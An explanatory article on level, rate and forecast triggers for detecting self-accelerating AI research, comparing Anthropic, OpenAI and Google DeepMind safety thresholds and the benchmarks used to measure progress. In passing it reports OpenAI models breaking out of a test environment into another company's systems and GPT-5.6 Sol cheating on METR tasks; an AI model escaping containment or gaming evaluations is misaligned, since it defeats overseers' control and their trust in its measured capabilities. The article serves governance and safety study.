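# Level-based and rate-based triggers for detecting self-accelerating AI progress

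## What level and rate triggers are meant to detect

In AI governance, a trigger is a condition that an AI developer or a government sets in advance and that obliges it to stop training new models, slow down, or add safeguards once the condition is met. Companies have set triggers for several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Self-accelerating progress is a less specific danger. AI might become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and then every other danger would arrive sooner, with less time to prepare for it. To detect this, a level trigger is based on tests of what AI systems can do, a rate trigger on measurements of how fast they are improving, and a forecast trigger on estimates of how much time remains.

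### How AI can speed up its own development

Building a new AI model takes a lot of ordinary research and engineering (AI R&D). People write code, prepare training data, choose and run experiments, and build what they learn into the next model. AI systems now do part of that work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Coding is only part of this work, but the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

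The loop closes when the research yields a better model and the company uses it to do more of the research. The next model then arrives sooner or turns out stronger, and the company puts that one to work too. The loop is quick in software because a developer can redeploy an improved model almost at once, whereas factories take time to produce better chips.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Current writers often call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains fizzle out.

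A feedback loop does not by itself produce acceleration. The research organisation Forethought explains that each doubling must also take less time than the one before, even though it is twice as large. Money earning a fixed rate of interest is a feedback loop, for example, but its doubling time stays the same. Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold AI research to a steady pace or slow it down. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that last three months or more. Anthropic has already met such a bottleneck in human code review, which can't keep up with the amount of code its engineers now merge. Ord stresses how long each trip round the loop takes. If that time stays fixed, progress can still speed up enormously, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

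Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all four obstacles, though they describe the evidence as mixed and in places indirect. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether or when acceleration will come, so the practical problem is to recognise it if it does.

### The three kinds of trigger

A level trigger fires when an AI system reaches a stated capability, whatever the pace of progress. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, sketched a simple example in which a lab gives each new model ten AI research tasks and pauses development if the model can do five of them on its own.

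A rate trigger fires when progress over some period exceeds the pace of an earlier baseline period by a stated factor. Davidson's version concerns software progress, the gains that come from better algorithms, data and methods with computing power held fixed. It fires if a company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in 18 months or less. Suppose the computing power the company needed to train a given model halved each year during the baseline period. Three years' worth of progress would then be an eightfold reduction, and the trigger would fire if the company achieved that within 18 months. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI, and Davidson would have the company pause at least temporarily while it finds out whether AI is the cause.

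A forecast trigger fires when the projected time until a dangerous level falls below a stated minimum. Chan and colleagues make a forecast that could be used in such a trigger, though they do not propose this. They extend the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and tentatively project that AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. If a developer had promised to act once that point was less than two years away, it would have had to act when the forecast was published in September 2026. With a one-year minimum, it would not have had to act until mid-2027.

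### What a rate trigger gains and what it gives up

A rate trigger is attractive because it directly measures the acceleration people fear, without requiring anyone to know in advance which skill will cause it. That skill could be an unusual one. For example, a model might be unremarkable at most research tasks but still speed up progress by producing training environments in bulk. A test made of ordinary research tasks could miss such a model, but the model's effect would show up in the pace of progress.

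Establishing a pace takes several measurements, all of which have to come after the acceleration has begun. One fast quarter is weak evidence of acceleration. Davidson asks for three years' worth of progress so that a "fluke" period will not set off the trigger.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out a further lag in the rate trigger they propose. Researchers achieve a new model's gain over its predecessor without the new model's help. By the time anyone measures that gain, the new model is available for the next round, which should go even faster. Anterola and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the trigger conservative, so every company should be willing to accept it. That seems right as an argument for getting companies to sign, but the lag is a defect in an alarm because it delays the warning.

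A level trigger can fire before any of this starts, because a company can test a model before putting it to work. But at present the company can only guess at the right level. Davidson, in a note described as rough research, sets the danger line at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, and supposes that this would take AI able to automate more than 75% of AI R&D tasks. A trigger set at 75% would fire after the line had been crossed if automating half the tasks is enough, and would make the company stop early, perhaps by years, if it takes 95%. Chan and colleagues say that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how tightly those tasks will constrain progress, and a company would want roughly that data to choose the level.

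Davidson's way around this is to require only that the test make it very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace of research. The test doesn't have to predict how much a model will speed up research. A company can meet this requirement by setting the bar for passing low, but it will then have to stop fairly often for models that would not have tripled the pace.

### Four ways a trigger can turn out

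Suppose progress begins to accelerate in January, AI reaches the dangerous level at the end of December, and the safeguards the trigger calls for take four months to put in place. If the trigger fires by the end of August, it gives a timely alarm, so the safeguards can take effect before the danger arrives. If it fires in October, it gives a late alarm, which is correct but of limited use. If it never fires, the result is a miss. If it fires in some other year, when AI was not accelerating progress and was not about to, it gives a false alarm.

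A lucky run of algorithmic discoveries can set off a rate trigger falsely, and so can a burst of spending on computing power if the measure does not account for that spending separately. A level trigger produces false alarms if its level is set too low, and late alarms and misses if it is set too high.

Timely alarms and false alarms are also hard to tell apart afterwards. If a company pauses and no acceleration follows, the pause may have prevented it, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Late alarms and misses are much easier to recognise, but by then the knowledge has lost most of its value. So a company cannot expect to tune a trigger by trial and error.

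False alarms and misses do different amounts of harm. A false alarm delays any benefits from the next models, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Tim Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, think good design can reduce the harm from delay, because the staff and computing power freed by a pause could go into spreading existing AI more widely and into safety research. The harm from a miss may be irreversible. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". That is a reason to tolerate some false alarms, and more of them where the required response is less disruptive.

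### Gradual and sudden acceleration

Davidson's rate trigger fires when AI progress reaches double its normal pace, as a warning before it reaches triple. This works only if there is enough time between the two for the warning to be useful. If progress goes from normal to triple between two measurements, the trigger fires late, as Davidson acknowledges. The test of ten research tasks is meant to cover that case.

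Writers often distinguish between slow and fast "takeoff". The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff as a dramatic rise in capabilities over perhaps days or hours. For setting a trigger, it is more useful to define speed relative to how often someone measures progress. Acceleration is gradual if several measurements fall between its start and the dangerous level, and sudden if at most one does. The same acceleration can then be gradual for a company that measures every month and sudden for a regulator that receives a report once a year.

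Progress can follow a smooth curve and still not accelerate gradually in this sense. The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing an earlier model of Davidson's in 2023, compared it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which you still would not want to ski down. In a numerical example from Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half without a jump, assuming that AI takes over all AI R&D, returns to research stay at their central estimates, and no other bottleneck appears. Under the same assumptions, the pace doubles after roughly nine and a half months and triples only about three months later. Davidson wants companies to measure their software progress every two months, which would give them one measurement, perhaps two, between the doubling that serves as a warning and the tripling it warns of.

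A level trigger works better here because it does not need a series of measurements. Even a very large jump from one model to the next will set it off, provided the company runs the test before using the new model in its research.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading US AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version of the page listed 1,171 names, and a later one listed 1,386.

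The signatories made up only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* the day after the letter was published. But they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

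Anthropic replied that it supported the petition. OpenAI came closer to stating a trigger, saying that AI may someday speed up the building of frontier models so much that everyone has to "pace the rate of AI advancement". This is a rate condition, but it doesn't specify a number. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead presented wide access to powerful AI as the safeguard, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

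The letter itself names no condition for slowing down. Anthropic had written in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and Fist and Khan make a political case for settling the first of these early. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how far automation will go, and a concrete threshold gives them something to agree on. (Someone who expects that AI will never reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it.)

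In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A company that had promised to stop at double the earlier pace could not have told from that range whether it had to stop.

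Some proposals don't depend on detecting acceleration. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that at the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Such a waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whether or not progress has sped up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers such measures too weak and wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible, which would not require a trigger, to buy time for negotiating an international slowdown with China.

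## How AI companies have worded their triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written conditions about self-accelerating progress into their safety policies before the open letter appeared. Each company has at least one level clause and one rate clause. Anthropic's rate clause is triggered when progress doubles, OpenAI's is triggered when it speeds up fivefold, and Google DeepMind's has no number. Only OpenAI's wording calls for a halt in development regardless of what competitors do.

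### Anthropic's wording from 2024 to early 2026

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, added one. A model could cross it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher (a level clause) or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (a rate clause).

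Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which measures each improvement in a model by the extra training computation that would have produced the same gain. If a new method improves a model as much as using ten times the computation would, it counts as a tenfold increase. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024, by multiplying yearly growth factors of 4.2 for the computing power used in training, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The rate clause would fire if the world's most capable model gained two years of growth at that rate in a single year. Because the growth compounds, that is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

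Squaring the yearly figure magnifies any error in it, and Anthropic called the last of the three factors an "informal estimate". If that factor was really 2, the threshold should have been about 550, and if it was 4, about 2,200. The numerical test also counted growth in computing power from any cause, so a burst of spending could have helped cause a false alarm. Spending alone could hardly have triggered the test, though, because training compute would have had to grow more than a hundredfold in a year.

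Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the two clauses into separate thresholds, with milder requirements for the one that was easier to meet. AI R&D-4 was the automation of an entry-level researcher. It required security that could stop most attackers short of a state, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. AI R&D-5 was the compression of two years of AI progress into one, and it required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic also set a checkpoint below both thresholds, which let it rule out the second without measuring the rate of progress: if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would assume that it had crossed neither threshold.

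Anthropic soon dropped the entry-level researcher standard. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0, issued two weeks later, replaced the standard with a single condition, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. This is a level clause expressed as a rate. It concerns what a model could do, so Anthropic could apply it before progress sped up, but would have to estimate how much the model would speed it up.

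### The doubling refers to capabilities

Version 3.0 did not make clear whether the rate of AI capability improvement or the productivity of researchers had to double. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the ambiguity when it issued version 3.1 in April and said that it meant the rate of capability improvement. Productivity is easier to double, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run an experiment. The productivity reading would therefore have made the trigger fire earlier.

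A footnote in version 3.1 gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress then means an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic does not say what this implies for software, but if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three normal years of progress. In this example, then, AI that speeds up only the algorithms must triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate. Davidson also put the danger line at a tripling. With Anthropic's 2024 growth estimates, the required software speed-up is slightly lower, at about 2.7 times.

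Anthropic also rebuilt the threshold in version 3.1 as two alternative conditions. The level clause returned in a much more demanding form: Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The rate clause now has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research.
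- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.

The second part prevents a company from triggering the clause by spending more, which was the weakness of the 2024 test. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which makes the clause easier to trigger. But the clause now compares progress with the pace it would have had without AI's contribution, rather than with the pace from 2018 to 2024, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI because AI did contribute.

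### The July 2026 revision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It makes the rate clause harder to trigger. Progress must now be double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and also double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead to" this.

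Suppose that before AI contributed much, capabilities rose by 10 points a year on some index during their fastest stretch. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 5 points a year without AI, but with AI's help it is still 10. This is a doubling under version 3.1, because 10 is twice the current pace without AI, but version 3.4 would require 20 points a year, twice the earlier peak.

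Anthropic says in its changelog that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. That's fair, but AI would already account for half of all progress in this example. If the slowdown eased, perhaps because new data centres opened, progress would speed up even if AI got no better at research. A clearer advantage of the revision is that one of its two comparisons is again with a measured pace. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

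The phrase "observe or expect" has appeared in every revision since April, and the 2024 text had "observed or projected". This wording allows a rate clause to be triggered by a forecast. The clause is still not a forecast trigger in the strict sense, because Anthropic sets no minimum time until a dangerous level and no limit on how far ahead it may look. The wording mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a company filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models.

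Anthropic has also changed how it handles doubtful cases. Under versions 2.0 and 2.1, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Since version 3.0, the threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so inconclusive evidence no longer brings in the stronger safeguards automatically.

### What Anthropic has to do

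In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews, but it does not plan to stop development. Its industry recommendations are more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

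Anthropic commits to delaying development in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at or near the threshold can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race with a competitor that can't make such an argument, which is when a pause would most weaken Anthropic's position. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it sets no trigger for doing so.

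### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI originally treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, Model Autonomy. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and its harms hard to reverse. The category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This trigger is level-based and does not require AI progress to have sped up, although it describes the model by its usefulness rather than by the tasks it can do. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must tighten security. OpenAI also wants to have made significant progress by then on the larger safety investments it will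 need at Critical.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is met when a model can carry out AI R&D entirely by itself, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a level clause, which requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a rate clause, which is met if the model brings about a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks for a generation in 2024.

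OpenAI leaves almost every term in the rate clause undefined. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and has no measure for deciding whether two improvements are equivalent. The lack of a measure seems the most serious problem. People could agree to read "several" as three, but they would need a scale to judge whether a new model is as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of o1. The critique also argues that the clause triggers too late, and proposes replacing it with a level trigger based on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

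OpenAI's response to the Critical tier is the strictest of the three companies'. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them when it published the framework, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted. Reaching Critical would therefore trigger a halt at once, but OpenAI could end it by writing its own standard and meeting it. OpenAI has since used the Critical tier for cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out capabilities at that level. If it handled self-improvement in the same way, an uncertain result would count in favour of halting.

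### Google DeepMind's two research thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has two "critical capability levels" for machine learning research, one of which is a rate clause despite the name. It applies when Google has used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google does not specify by what factor progress must accelerate, over what period or by what measure, or whether it means its own progress or the whole field's. The clause has no equivalent of Anthropic's "or expect", so it cannot be met before the acceleration has happened.

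The other is a level clause, which covers a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" most naturally means every team, but a reader could take it to mean at least one, which would trigger the clause much earlier. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. A model that could do all the work at three times the cost of human researchers would satisfy Anthropic's level clause but probably not Google's.

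Google recommends level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND for the rate clause, and level 4 for the level clause. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4, and it allows itself a lower level if, for example, its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that version 3.0 would extend this requirement to large-scale internal use, and Google's examples of high-risk internal use include automating machine learning research. Google may therefore continue developing the model, but it has to approve a safety case before using the model to develop its successors.

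Google also has the closest thing to a forecast trigger, an "alert threshold" set below each critical level. It is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. The minimum warning time is therefore the interval between assessments, although Google does not state its length. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google must examine how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold, so a change in the rate of progress can change the level at which Google acts.

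### Choosing the baseline period

A factor of two or five is meaningful only relative to a known baseline. Anthropic's original baseline was 2018 to 2024. AI did little of the research in those years, and six years is long enough to even out fast and slow periods. But a fixed baseline goes out of date if, for example, a lasting increase in investment raises the normal pace, so a trigger that uses one needs a separate condition about the cause of the acceleration.

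A trigger that fires when the pace of progress doubles could miss sustained acceleration if its baseline is updated every year. If the pace rises by half each year, it never doubles from one year to the next, so the trigger would never fire, even though progress would be about five times its original pace after four years. With a fixed baseline, the same trigger would fire in the second year. Google's "historical rates" could mean either kind of baseline.

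OpenAI's baseline is a single year, 2024, which may have been unusually fast. Its framework notes that advances in reasoning had allowed it to develop and release better models "more often than ever", and its example of a normal generation, from o1 to o3, is a step between two reasoning models. If so, five times the 2024 pace is a harder threshold to reach than it appears.

Anthropic also raises the bar by currently comparing progress with the fastest stretch instead of the average. Requiring three generations prevents one lucky model from setting the standard, but luck probably still contributes to the fastest of several stretches. Anthropic doesn't give a date after which AI's contribution became significant. AI wrote very little of the company's code before February 2025, which suggests a cut-off around then. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled used a baseline that ran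 until October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research during those later months, that baseline is too fast and the estimate understates how much AI has accelerated progress.

### The clauses side by side

The table includes Anthropic's superseded clauses from versions 2.1 and 3.0 for comparison.

| Company | Clause | Kind | Baseline | Factor | Duration | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
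| Anthropic, version 2.1 | AI R&D-4: automates an entry-level researcher | Level | None | None | None | Security against most non-state attackers; written case on misaligned goals |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration | Rate, observed or projected | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 (about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute) | One year | At least security against state attackers; written case expected |
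| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Model could fit two years of progress into one | Level, expressed as a rate | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | One year | Planned safeguards and risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost | Level | None | None | None | As for version 3.0 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Dramatic acceleration, plausibly due to automation | Rate, observed or expected | Expected pace without AI, and fastest pace over three or more generations without significant AI help | 2 | Two years' progress in one; no minimum period of observation | As for version 3.0 |
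| OpenAI | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Level | Researchers' work in 2024 | None | None | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator: superhuman research agent | Level | None | None | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator: faster model generations | Rate | Pace in 2024 | 5 | "Several months" | Same halt |
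| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Rate | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" | None given | Security level 3; safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1: replaces any AI research team at similar cost | Level | None | None | None | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it; same safety case |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: may reach a critical level before the next assessment | Forecast | None | None | Interval between assessments, length not given | Closer assessment and a response plan |

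## Choosing the measure of progress for a rate trigger

A rate clause needs a measure of progress as well as a factor and a baseline. The main candidates are a capability index, the doubling time of the time horizon, the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed capability, and the growth of effective compute. The choice can decide whether a trigger fires. For a speed-up in 2024, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor of 1.95 on a capability index and about 1.75 on time horizons. A trigger set at 1.8 would have fired on the capability index but not on time horizons.

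### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Early models score close to zero on a hard benchmark and later models score close to 100% on an easy one, so a single benchmark can't measure progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score.

The method is close to item response theory, a standard tool in psychology and educational testing. An examiner can't observe a student's ability directly, only right and wrong answers, so the theory treats ability and question difficulty as unknown positions on a single line and infers both from the answers. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the main purpose is to establish where each person stands on that line.

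Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of students and whole benchmarks in the place of questions. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steeper if its tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit stronger scores 88%, and a model one unit weaker scores 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. The original paper had 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

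Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put all the results on the same scale. Suppose GPT-4 and o1 have both been tested on an easy benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 on a hard one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common, but o1's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. In data up to late 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes the index rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The units are arbitrary, but this doesn't affect a rate trigger, which uses only the slope ratio (the recent yearly gain divided by the earlier one).

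A single number hides differences between skills. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its index score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. This matters for self-accelerating progress because a company could make its models much better at AI research but little better at anything else, and the index would average the two. Epoch also calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and the software engineering index is probably closer to what a trigger should measure. None of these indices corrects for developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks.

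Epoch can update the index as soon as new results arrive, although a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a rating. Each update refits the whole index, so the ratings of old models can shift even if nobody has retested them. A slope ratio of 2.05 could therefore become 1.95 a few months later without any change in the models.

Epoch publishes the index's code, so anyone can calculate it for released models, and a company can also calculate it for its own unreleased models. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). But whoever chooses the benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two equally hard halves would double its weight.

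### Why the error grows at the frontier

The curve in the formula is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score increase from 50% to 53% corresponds to a gain of about 0.12 units of capability. An increase from 95% to 98% corresponds to about 0.95 units, eight times as much. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore overwhelm the estimated gain near the top of the scale, though they would hardly affect it near the middle.

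Measuring the newest models well therefore requires benchmarks on which they score somewhere in the middle. If there are few such benchmarks, the models' positions depend on a few informative scores and many near 100%. Adding a benchmark that every model fails does not help much, because scores near 0% lie on the flat part at the other end of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

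A rate trigger is very vulnerable to this problem because the recent slope depends on the newest models, whose measurements have the largest errors. The baseline comes from older models, for which plenty of suitable tests exist.

### The doubling time of the time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. To get a rate of progress, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates, and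 the slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures suggest that progress has sped up, but they also depend on which tasks are used. METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced or revised some others. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Someone who took the baseline from the old set and the recent pace from the new one would find a 26% acceleration caused only by the change in tasks.

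Errors that affect all models in the same proportion are harmless because they shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human completion times. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might alter the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

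This is reassuring about the long-run trend but less so about the most recent models, where the errors are not proportional. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. METR suspects that the larger drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

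In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. A single measurement this uncertain can't show whether the pace has doubled over the past year.

Models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. In November *AI R&D-relevant model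 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added an index called MCI to METR's time-horizon analysis. The paper's full title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, skips some releases, and publishes horizons only for public models. A company could run similar tests on its internal models, but it would need METR's help or its own set of tasks, because METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

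### The fall in computing power needed for a fixed capability

Davidson's rate trigger relies on this measure of software progress, which researchers also call algorithmic efficiency.

Ho and colleagues estimate it from public data. They first compare models of different sizes within families that share a training recipe, to find how much capability rises with computing power alone. On average, ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units. They then subtract this effect from the progress of frontier models, which leaves about 0.3 units a year that must come from better methods. Getting the same gain from computing power alone would take about 6 times as much of it each year.

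The plausible range, however, runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods did not improve. Much of the uncertainty comes from the first step, which had only three usable families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The LLaMA 2 models imply a yearly factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less but have no strong reason to drop it.

Such uncertainty makes it hard to translate a trigger for overall progress into one for software. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate, better methods supply 0.3 of the yearly 0.55 units and computing power supplies the other 0.25. To double overall progress while the contribution of computing power stays the same, methods would have to supply 0.85 units, nearly three times as much as before. But the range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. At the low end, software progress would have to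 speed up 6.5 times to double the overall pace, and at the high end only about twice. (A trigger that compares two periods of software progress is on firmer ground than these figures suggest, because an error in the effect of computing power biases both periods in the same direction, though not by the same proportion.)

A developer can do better than this with its own training records. Davidson says many companies already measure how fast their methods reduce the computing power they need, and he wants them to do so every two months. Outsiders cannot check the result without access to those records. The measurement can also mislead if the company uses small models to save money, because some methods may help more in large training runs. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

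### Gains made after initial training

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually count the computing power used in a model's training run. Much recent progress has come from later steps, such as training a model to reason at length before answering, or giving it better tools. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

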